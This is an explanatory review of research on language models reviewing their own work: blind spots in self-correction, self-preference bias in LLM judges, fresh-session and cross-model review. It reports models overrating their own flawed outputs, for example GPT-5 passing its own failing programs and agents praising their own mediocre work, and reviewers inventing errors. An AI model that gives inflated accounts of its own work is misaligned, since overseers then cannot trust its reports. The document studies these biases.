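Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Without usable advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points.

Sticking to an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, so Kumaran and colleagues also worked out how confident the model should have been. Suppose it is 80% sure of answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should fall to

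(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

The table shows how far Gemma's average confidence was above or below the ideal, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agreed with first answer | +5 | +9 |
| Contradicted first answer | −30 | +9 |

When the model couldn't see its first answer, its confidence in that answer was almost perfectly calibrated without advice, but it became far too unsure when advice disagreed. Showing the answer masked this overreaction by raising the model's confidence. Removing a model's earlier answer may therefore make its judgement worse if the new prompt contains criticism.

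Two further tests rule out simple explanations. In one, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the text in its context. In the other, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before, so it doesn't depend on the model favoring text in the prompt over facts stored in its weights.

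*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) reports that six open models expressed up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the models' answers as a user's brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

This resembles the result for code, but it may be a different bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that confidence was higher whether or not the answer was right. If confidence rises equally in both cases, a model becomes more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

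### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a theory of why models leave errors in their own turn uncorrected. Each step of writing changes a model's internal state, and a small disturbance at one step affects the next. They combine these effects into a matrix. Its spectral radius, ρ (the size of its largest eigenvalue), determines whether a disturbance grows or dies out when the matrix acts on it repeatedly. They argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then grows until the model's own predictions support it.

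Their measurements fit this pattern. Two models trained on example answers had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of over 60%. Two that were also trained by trial and error, with rewards for right answers, had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10%. But the difference in training could explain both the ρ values and the blind spots.

The theory also doesn't match the experiment it is meant to explain. It treats an error from the user as words in the prompt and an error by the model as a disturbance of its internal state. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are words that the experimenter put in the prompt, and they differ only in which turn they appear in.

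The explanation of "Wait" has a further problem. Petrova and Vejsiu measure how strongly a word disturbs the model's state, and say that it triggers correction if the result exceeds

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is 0.95, this threshold is 0.026, and "Wait" passes with a score of 0.243. But according to the theory, a model with that ρ has no blind spot, so "Wait" has nothing to fix. Once ρ reaches 1, the threshold is zero or negative and any word would pass, which is why Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call it vacuous there. In their proof, they also first derive that the score must be below the threshold, then reverse the inequality with little justification. As it stands, the theory doesn't explain why the turn matters.

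### Commitment or conversation role

Khullar and colleagues describe a model's earlier output as a commitment that biases its later judgement. Kumaran and colleagues similarly suggest that models have a drive for self-consistency. Both groups compare this with how people tend to defend their choices.

A person's commitment to their work is a state of mind that can persist when the work is out of sight, but a language model has no such state outside its weights and context. When Khullar and colleagues tested the previous-turn format, they inserted the saved patch into the conversation as text. GPT-5 would have processed that text the same way if a programmer had happened to type the same words. The fact that GPT-5 wrote the patch can therefore affect its judgment only through how its weights respond to the patch's text.

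A simpler explanation is that models learn from training examples in which the assistant's turn mostly contains good answers, so when they predict how a conversation continues, they tend to treat the assistant's text as right. This fits Tsui's evidence well. The models left most of the planted errors uncorrected even though they had not written them and so had no choice to defend.

Conversation role can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches accurately even in its own turn, and GPT-5 rated its own patches accurately in a user turn. The ratings became less accurate when a model's own patch stood in its own turn. Perhaps the patch has to look like something the model would write before the label has much effect. It might also contain mistakes that the model is prone to, which are easier to overlook in a turn that normally contains right answers. (Self-preference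 alone would have distorted the ratings in the user turn as well.)

Stated authorship has less consistent effects. It barely affected ratings of code, but when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, the bias disappeared. Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time when it could see the first one and 31.3% when it couldn't. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models arguments against their answers, sometimes adding that the argument was the model's own earlier output. When told this, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average, although the effect was under one point for two of them.

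Commitment to an answer doesn't easily explain this last result, because the label made models more likely to give up the answer they had just chosen. The result makes more sense if models treat their own output as a reliable source, whichever side it supports. A source also matters more when the claim is hard to check. A model can look for the fault in a patch, but if it has no information about a city's latitude, it has little to go on except who gave the answer. That might explain why stated authorship had so little effect on ratings of code, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

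"Commitment" is a reasonable name for the pattern but doesn't explain it well. The assistant role alone is enough to explain why models leave planted errors uncorrected partway through an answer. When models rate finished work, the role seems to matter mainly if they also wrote the text. An experimenter could test this by having a second model reword the first model's patch without changing what it does, then putting each version in the first model's turn for it to rate. If the wording triggers the bias, the first model should rate the reworded patch more accurately.

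### Newer models

No published experiment appears to have measured either the blind spot or the bias in ratings in models released in late 2026. Most leading models now reason before they answer, and reasoning largely removed the blind spot in Tsui's tests. Reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias in ratings, so the older results suggest that this bias is more likely than the blind spot to remain.

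The closest recent evidence is about whether models distinguish their own turn at all. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same neutral text in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the opening instructions. They tested 25 open models, including new ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. In 13 of them, the activations for text in the assistant's turn clearly differed from those for the same text in the other two positions. Seven of the 13 also tended to answer "you" when asked who had written that text, although the researchers had supplied all the texts.

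Changing a few components of the activations removed these claims of authorship in all six models tested. The models still correctly reported the last number in the text, so the edits hadn't simply damaged their ability to read it. Qwen3.8-27B had the distinctive activations, but two earlier models with the same architecture, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, did not. The influence of the assistant's turn may therefore change between versions of a model.

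Li and colleagues didn't test whether the models caught errors, but their results suggest a way to test this. If these activations cause leniency, the 13 models that have them should overrate faulty work in their own turn more than the other 12 do. Removing the activations should then make the ratings more accurate, even with the work still in the model's own turn.

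## Review by the same model in a fresh session

Few users can edit a model's activations, but anyone can open a new conversation, paste in the work and ask for a review. This takes the work out of the model's own turn and also removes the rest of the old conversation. Losing that context could help or hurt the review.

### From rechecking to separate checking

The simplest approach is to ask the model to recheck its work in the same conversation. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported that models often did worse after rechecking their reasoning without outside feedback. A recheck can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. If a recheck corrects 4 of its 20 wrong answers but makes 8 of its 80 right answers wrong, its score falls to 76, even though it changed wrong answers at twice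 the rate of right ones.

In Chain-of-Verification, which Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed in the same year, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers them, and then writes a final version. In the strictest form, it answers each question without seeing the draft. If the draft says that a bridge opened in 1932, the model has to answer "When did the bridge open?" from what it knows, because it can't copy the date.

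Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested how much hiding the draft helps. Eight open models judged their own solutions to maths, science and common-sense problems, either with the solution in view throughout or after answering checking questions without seeing it. With the solution hidden, the models rejected 59% of wrong solutions, up from 55%, and still accepted 89% of right ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, that is a rise in AUROC from 0.72 to 0.74. The gain varied widely between models. Qwen 2.5 14B's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71, while that of GPT-OSS 120B, a much better judge of its own work, stayed at about 0.90.

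Models have also become better at correcting themselves since 2023. When Samanta and colleagues had models find and correct their own errors without outside help, six models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families gained less than one point of accuracy or became less accurate. The two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI released in 2025, gained 20 and 22 points. Some of this gain may come from generating more text, since the larger model's first answers averaged about 530 tokens and one version of the correction process added nearly 10,900. Repeated answering alone doesn't explain the gain, though, because a majority vote over ten separate answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points.

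*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models check their own solutions much more accurately after training for that task. The 2023 result therefore no longer holds for language models in general, and any advantage of a fresh session must now be measured against better same-session review.

### Thirty pieces of work with 150 planted errors

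The best-known direct comparison is Song's experiment on Cross-Context Review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each piece: one false fact, one contradiction, one problem that would show up in real use, one passage that readers could misunderstand and one omission. For example, a function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day, and a script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

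The same model then reviewed every piece three times in each of four conditions, which makes 360 reviews. Song later revised the paper and withdrew some of its claims. The table uses the corrected figures, with precision and recall from a reanalysis by Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*

| Condition | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
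| One review in the same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(F1 is the average over individual reviews, so it differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the other two columns.)

In Song's study, the fresh session found slightly fewer errors than a single review in the same session, although people who recommend fresh eyes usually expect them to find more. Its small lead in F1 came from raising fewer false alarms. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been real faults, because Song gave credit only for planted errors and Claude presumably made mistakes of its own when it wrote the pieces.

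In the revised analysis, only the fresh session's advantage over a second review in the same session remained significant (p = .004). Its lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = .26), and its lead over the new session with the request wasn't significant either.

The surviving result also has a simpler possible explanation. In the prompts Song published, the second same-session review began by telling the model that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before. A model that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already reported and look for new problems. The score probably didn't combine the lists from both reviews, since the second review's recall was lower than a single review's. So the low score may reflect the instruction to look for something new rather than the influence of the old conversation.

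### Why the first version looked stronger

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, with p-values of .008 or less. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), a follow-up experiment, still quotes some of those figures. The figures came from statistical tests on the first of three runs. The F1 scores for each run show how much the results depended on which run was tested.

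| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| One review in the same session | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| New session, work and original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second review in the same session | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The fresh session led the single same-session review by 11.5 points in the first run, trailed it by 3.6 in the second, and came last of the three remaining conditions in the third. The same model, reviewing the same 30 pieces, found 56 of the planted errors in the first run, 37 in the second and 29 in the third. An average lead of 1.5 points means very little because one condition can move by 13.5 points between runs.

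The remaining advantage also depends on the first run. The fresh session beat the second same-session review by 18.5 points in run 1 and 2.5 points in run 2, and lost by 0.2 in run 3, so about nine-tenths of its average lead comes from one run. The significance test averages the runs before comparing the 30 pieces of work, so it doesn't account for this variation. It can show that the advantage appears across many pieces, but not that it would appear in a fourth run.

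Song excluded the third run of the single same-session review after auditing the records. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's unedited output. It was also the condition's worst run, and excluding it raises the unadjusted p-value for the fresh session's lead from .021 to .26. The other same-model records contain no raw output either, and Song describes them as unverified rather than clean.

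Language also complicates the comparison. In the first run, Claude wrote 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in English, while most reviews in the other conditions were in Korean. If Claude reasons better in English, this favoured the fresh session. But the scoring program compared the words of each finding with Korean descriptions, so it may have given English reviews too little credit. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

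The program's scoring was also imprecise in any language. It gave points for the right line number, shared words and the right type of error, and an exact line number was enough by itself to count as finding the bug. A reviewer who complained about a variable's name could therefore get credit for finding a bug on the same line.

Song also used the method on the paper itself. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, and a later one found 10 problems with its references, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. These errors occurred naturally and were well worth finding, but nobody checked whether the session that wrote the draft would have found them. Both reviews took place before the first version appeared, and that version still based its claims on a single run.

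A fresh session may still help. The results varied so much that three runs could easily miss a real advantage of several points. The experiment supports using a fresh session over asking "are you sure you found everything?" in the old one, but even that finding needs repeating with the same prompt and language in both conditions.

### Reviewing more than once

The follow-up experiment, *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether several fresh reviews help more than one, using the same 30 pieces and the same model. In two conditions, a reviewer asked questions about the work after the first review, and a second session saw those questions when it reviewed the work. In one of these conditions, the second session also saw answers from another session. In a third condition, two sessions reviewed the work separately and Song combined their lists.

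| Reviews | Planted errors found (of 5) | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 30% | 53% | 37.6% |
| Two, the second with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 20% | 59% | 29.3% |
| Two, the second with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 20% | 61% | 30.3% |
| Two separate, lists combined | 3.10 | 9.70 | 17% | 62% | 26.3% |

When the review included questions and answers, reviewers found 0.39 more errors per piece in a second round, but the number of false alarms rose by 62%, or about eight extra false alarms for each extra error found. In a pilot, some reviewers also began to criticise the answers instead of the work. In one case, three of the four new findings were about the answers.

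Song concludes that one round is best, because a model that has run out of real errors invents others under pressure to find something. But the two separate reviews produced the most false alarms, and the second reviewer didn't know about the first. A simpler explanation is that each review finds a few real errors and raises a batch of false alarms. The second review finds many of the same errors as the first, but many of its false alarms are new, so combining the lists lowers precision.

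The scoring makes the drop look somewhat worse than it is, because a correct finding that appears in both lists also lowers precision. Without duplicates, F1 is roughly 41% for one review, 37% for two rounds with questions and answers, and 35% for two separate reviews, so one review is still ahead, but by less. The ranking also depends on how heavily missed errors count. With the weighted formula at β = 3, two rounds with questions and answers score 0.51 and a single review scores 0.49.

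When Song counted a finding only if at least two of three separate reviews contained it, F1 rose from 37.6% to 39.3%. The gain is small for three times the work, but it shows that repetition needn't be harmful. Keeping every finding raises recall, while keeping only those that several reviews share filters out false alarms.

The single fresh review found 53% of the planted errors here and only 27% in the first experiment. Song attributes the difference to a new scoring program that handles Korean better. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reviews also contained twice as many findings (9.3 per piece compared with 4.5), and the scoring program doesn't affect how many findings a model writes. Something about the reviews must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the language. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to how many errors Claude would miss elsewhere.

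### Other comparisons of old and new context

Several other experiments from 2026 compare a clean context with one that contains earlier material, though most don't test reviewing directly. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, studied agents that rebuild whole programs. They took code that an agent had already worked on for 8 to 12 hours, then either resumed the agent's session or handed the code to a series of new three-hour sessions. They did this with three programs and two models.

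The new sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, which would happen about once in 64 times if the two approaches were equally good. By the end, they were clearly ahead in only one. In that comparison, the resumed agent spent its first hour checking syntax highlighting, the only unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The new agents did not have the earlier conversation, but they knew what the program was for. They read the notes and the manual, tried many features, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. The comparisons had few runs and measured building rather than reviewing, though both involve choosing what to check.

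A long context might also make a model stop checking sooner. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested this by taking reasoning that a model had almost finished, cutting off the last 64 tokens, and having the model complete it again with different amounts of text in the prompt. With extra text or earlier turns in the context, the models ended their reasoning more often and used fewer words associated with doubt and self-checking. Since the reasoning up to the cut was identical, the added context must have caused the change. A fresh session could therefore help even if the old conversation contained nothing misleading.

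Telling a model to disregard the old conversation is a poor substitute for removing it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested ways to restore models' normal answers after false claims in a conversation had put them under pressure. Telling the model to start afresh worked for 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, and asking it to verify its answer worked for 3. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked for 11, and deleting it worked for all 14, as one would expect.

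Recognising an error doesn't always remove its influence either. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that in Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the structure of a wrong draft in the context generally affected a model's next attempt even when the model had correctly identified the draft as wrong. Some models recovered, and a few results were better than without a draft. A user whose model has found a serious fault may still do better to request a new solution in a new session than a revision in the old one.

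A fresh session can't remove errors that come from the model's weights. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. They worked in a fresh context and did not know which model had given each answer. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six still had odds of accepting their own errors that were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 50% to 79% of comparable errors of its own. GPT-5 did much better with its failing patches, recognising nearly all of them in a new conversation. Perhaps a failing patch contains a fault that the model can find by reading, whereas a model that has misread a scan will probably misread it again.

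### Whether the reviewer should see the request

Suppose a user asks for a program that lists invoices by due date, and the model writes one that lists them by issue date. The code runs, its comments match what it does, and another user might want exactly this program. A reviewer who sees only the code cannot tell that it is wrong.

But in Song's reanalysis, most reviewers did slightly better without the request. Claude and three models from other developers reviewed the same 30 pieces in fresh sessions. The last column includes failed calls, such as timeouts, as reviews that found nothing.

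| Reviewer | F1 with request | F1 without | Change | Change, failed calls as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | −0.2 | +0.9 |

The difference for Claude wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Song didn't test the other three. For those three, withholding the request raised recall by 1.4 to 4.4 points and lowered precision by about one point, so the reviewers may have become a little more critical. Song suggests that a reviewer with the request checks the work against the stated requirements, while one without it has to look harder at the work itself. This is plausible, but the prompt with the request also told the reviewer that an AI had produced the work, and the other prompt didn't.

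More importantly, the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether seeing the user's request helps a reviewer. A reviewer can notice that Saturday isn't a working day, or that two paragraphs contradict each other, without knowing what the user asked for. If most of the planted errors are of this kind, the request mainly adds to what the reviewer has to read. The result would probably be different if half the errors were departures from the request.

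Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, came closer to such a test. Three coding models each attempted 113 programming tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the results using two review tools. The reviewer saw either the code alone or the code with the full record of how the coding model had produced it, including the request, the model's messages and commands, and the test results. To get a list of known problems, the researchers had a model compare each program with the task description and a reference solution, so the list could include failures to do what the user had asked.

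With the full record, the reviewers found 25.9% of the known problems on average, compared with 23.0% from the code alone. But the record didn't help when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its own code, the case closest to self-evaluation. Of 185 known problems, it found 30 with one tool and 31 with the other from the code alone, and 28 and 30 with the full record. The reviewers opened only about a tenth of the record's text, so they may have missed the useful parts.

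Average recall rose to 29.0% when Luo and colleagues shortened the record, keeping the request and the coding model's messages but removing the commands and their output. With the shorter record, GPT-5.6 Sol found 31 and 40 of the 185 problems in its own code. It wrote fewer comments than when it saw only the code (204 and 217, compared with 244 and 251), so it didn't find more problems just by writing more comments. The researchers didn't measure precision, because a comment that doesn't match a problem on their list may still be right.

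One of their examples shows how a trace of production can help a reviewer. A coding model had to add a feature to a Python data-conversion library, and wrote that the new code would still respect any conversion rules that developers had registered. The reviewer tested this claim with a rule that always returned 999. The new code returned 1, so it was ignoring the rule. The false claim could have misled a reviewer who trusted it, but this one treated it as something to check.

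These results don't show the effect of the request alone, because every version of the record also included other information about how the model had worked. But they are evidence against a general policy of showing the reviewer as little as possible. Luo and colleagues also had reviewers inspect the code first and consult the record afterwards. These reviewers did better than those who saw only the code, for every coding model and both tools, with an average recall of 27.1%. Reviewers who had the request and messages from the start did better still on average, so the experiment gives no evidence that a reviewer needs to form a first opinion without them.

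## Separate evaluators and different models

A model that reviews its own work in a fresh session still has the same weights, so it has the same gaps in knowledge and the same taste in code and prose. A designer who wants to change those needs a different model, or a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

### When a model prefers its own text

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favoured their own news summaries over others. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. With summaries, however, it is hard to tell how much of this preference is justified.

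Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using maths, general-knowledge and coding problems with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The models that solved more problems also tended to be better judges (correlations of .71 to .90). When only one of two maths answers was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, its answer was the right one 96.6% of the time.

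But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose a model is right on 96 of 100 such problems and prefers its own answer on all 96, as well as on 3 of the 4 it got wrong. Then it is correct in 97% of the cases where it prefers its own answer (96 of 99), but it has caught only one of its four errors. The second figure is more useful to someone who wants a reviewer to find errors.

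Even the 86% is hard to interpret, because a model's wrong answers are mostly on questions that are hard for it, and it may be bad at judging anyone's answers to those questions. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and had the judge compare it with the same better answer. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after this substitution.

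The remainder varied between models. On one general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% probability of being the better one, almost exactly what it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models'. So some of the larger models do seem to have a real bias.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a much larger bias in a newer model. They gave 12 models a program and one test at a time, and asked whether the program passed. They already knew the answers from running the tests. For each judge, they calculated

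ratio = share of its own failed tests that it marks as passed / average share for unrelated models' failed tests

A judge with no self-preference has a ratio of 1. Qwen3 235B had a ratio of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8, and GPT-5 had 20. Part of GPT-5's ratio reflects programming skill rather than self-preference, since a better programmer's remaining mistakes are subtler and harder for anyone to spot. But on tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs had failed, GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's. The problem was hard to see from GPT-5's overall accuracy, because it judged 97% of all the tests correctly.

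Some models are biased against their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, of 20 models, 8 favoured their own work, 9 marked it down and 3 showed no measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own work down the most, even though it was somewhat lenient towards its own programs in the experiment by Pombal and colleagues. The direction of the bias apparently depends on the task and on how researchers measure it.

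### Why a model might favour its own text

One proposed cause is that models favour text they find predictable. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which they calculate from the probability a model gives to each token of a text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. A model's own output usually has lower perplexity for that model than other text does, because the model produced it by choosing likely tokens. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in 2024 that model judges favour text with low perplexity, and that this causes self-preference. On their account, a model would also favour an essay by another writer if it read like the model's own.

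Predictability doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues tested nine open models as judges, the models were about 1.5 times as likely to pass their own failing programs as those of other models, even among the quarter of programs they found most predictable. The ratio varied more with recognition, from 1.9 for programs that the judge correctly identified as its own to 0.7 for those it didn't.

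This doesn't show that recognition causes the bias, because both could come from the judge's belief about how to solve the problem. A judge that reads a program and finds exactly the solution it would have written has a reason both to identify the program as its own and to think the solution is right.

In some settings, labels alone affect scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges gave their own items an average score of 5.16 when the items were labelled correctly and 4.60 when they were attributed to another model. The items were identical, so predictability can't explain the gap. But hiding the labels does little to remove the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, even without names attached. Revealing the names unexpectedly reduced the bias,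 but only by about 8%. The models also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own answers, so a model from the same family may be a poor independent reviewer.

### Checking by another model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared these choices directly. They had models check solutions by themselves, by relatives from the same family and by models from other families, on nine sets of problems. To measure how much a checker helps, they imagined a system that keeps generating solutions until the checker accepts one. In the long run, the share of correct solutions it delivers equals the checker's precision, which here means the share of accepted solutions that are right. So

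gain = checker's precision − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the checker accepts 54 of those 60 solutions. If the checker also accepts 24 of the 40 wrong solutions, its precision is 54/78, or 69%, which is a gain of 9 percentage points over the solver's 60% accuracy. If it accepts only 8 wrong solutions, its precision is 54/62, or 87%, and the gain is 27 points.

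Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from having a model from another family check them. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong solutions it accepted. The strongest models gained almost nothing from self-checking, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the two older families.

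Some of this advantage arises because strong models have less room to improve. A model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain at most 5 points from any checker, whereas the outside solvers it checks are weaker on average. Roytburg and colleagues' control shows that a strong model's own mistakes are also the hard ones. The link between similarity and false acceptances is better evidence that independence helps, because Lu and colleagues also found it when they looked only at pairs of models from different families.

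However, models from different companies still tend to make some of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. If two models get the same 10 questions wrong, a user who trusts any answer they agree on will therefore accept about 6 wrong answers, instead of the 3 or so expected by chance.

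Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. The second finding is a problem for anyone who wants a reviewer that is both capable and independent. The questions may partly explain it. A well-written wrong option attracts people as well as models, and if good models fall only for the most tempting options, they will tend to choose the same ones. Reviewing an essay doesn't involve choosing from a list of options, so the 60% figure doesn't apply directly.

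Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect a judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

### Two reviewers from different companies

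Song also used the fresh-session reviews of the 30 pieces, which Claude had produced, to test whether another company's model, GPT-5.4, finds different errors than Claude does. GPT-5.4's F1 score was higher than Claude's, but not significantly. Two reviewers with similar scores can still find different errors.

To compare which errors two reviewers found, Song used the Jaccard index:

overlap = errors that both reviewers found / errors that at least one found

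In the first run, Claude found 56 errors in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the 85 distinct errors, an overlap of 41.2%. Two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52.2% on average, but the 41.2% comes from a single run, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The average overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4 was 46.1%, in reviews where GPT-5.4 also saw the original request. The difference between the averages is therefore about 6 points rather than 11.

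The overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds. If two unrelated reviewers each find a random 20% of the errors, their overlap will be about 11%, but if each finds 50%, it will be about 33%. A better test of independence is to compare the number of shared errors with the number expected by chance. Claude found 37% of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 43%, so independent reviewers would have shared about 24. The two models shared 35, so they still tended to find and miss the same errors.

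Even so, combining their lists looked worthwhile. The table shows how many planted errors different pairs of reviews found. The second comparison leaves out one piece of work because a GPT-5.4 review of it failed.

| Pair of reviews | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4, all pieces | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| Claude twice, all pieces | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, 29 pieces | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |
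| GPT-5.4 twice, 29 pieces | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |

The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews (p = .006), but its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews could easily be due to chance (p = .184). A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. So the mixed pair may have won mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer in that comparison, not because the two models differed. The gap also comes from a favourable set of runs. Across all the combinations Song examined, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. These figures exclude false alarms, which also add up when two lists are combined.

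The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, support the same conclusion, since a reviewer's findings can easily differ from Claude's by being wrong. Like GPT-5.4, Gemini comes from a different company than Claude, and it shared even fewer findings with Claude than GPT-5.4 did, but its F1 was no better than that of Claude reviewing its own work.

Song's experiment can't separate the two explanations because it had only one producer. To separate them, an experimenter would have GPT-5.4 write half of the pieces and have both models review everything. If ability matters most, GPT-5.4 should be the better reviewer for both halves. If independence matters most, each model should do better on the other's work.

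The results may also depend on the kind of work. For the technical tutorials, every outside reviewer had a higher F1 than Claude under any condition, but for code, Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1, 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4's better condition. Song didn't test these differences for significance. In Song's similar comparison using published results from another set of model errors, a mixed pair found only 0.5 points more than two reviews by the same model, well within the range of chance.

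An outside model also has its own false beliefs. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from such beliefs. Most of these were claims that some real feature or tool didn't exist, presumably because the reviewer's training data didn't cover it. Someone who acts on such a claim will delete correct instructions.

Adding a third model to the mixed pair raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%. Voting was more effective against self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues had five models from different families vote on the program tests, the GPT-5 ratio fell from 20 to about 4, still well above 1.

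### A separate evaluator in long software projects

These experiments count errors in finished work. In practice, a developer may want a reviewer that repeatedly sends work back for improvement. In March 2026, a developer at Anthropic described building such a system with two Claude agents, a generator that wrote an application and an evaluator that judged it.

The developer had noticed that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, especially in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. Having a separate agent judge the work did not by itself remove this leniency, because the evaluator was still a language model and tended to rate language models' text and designs generously. But the developer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

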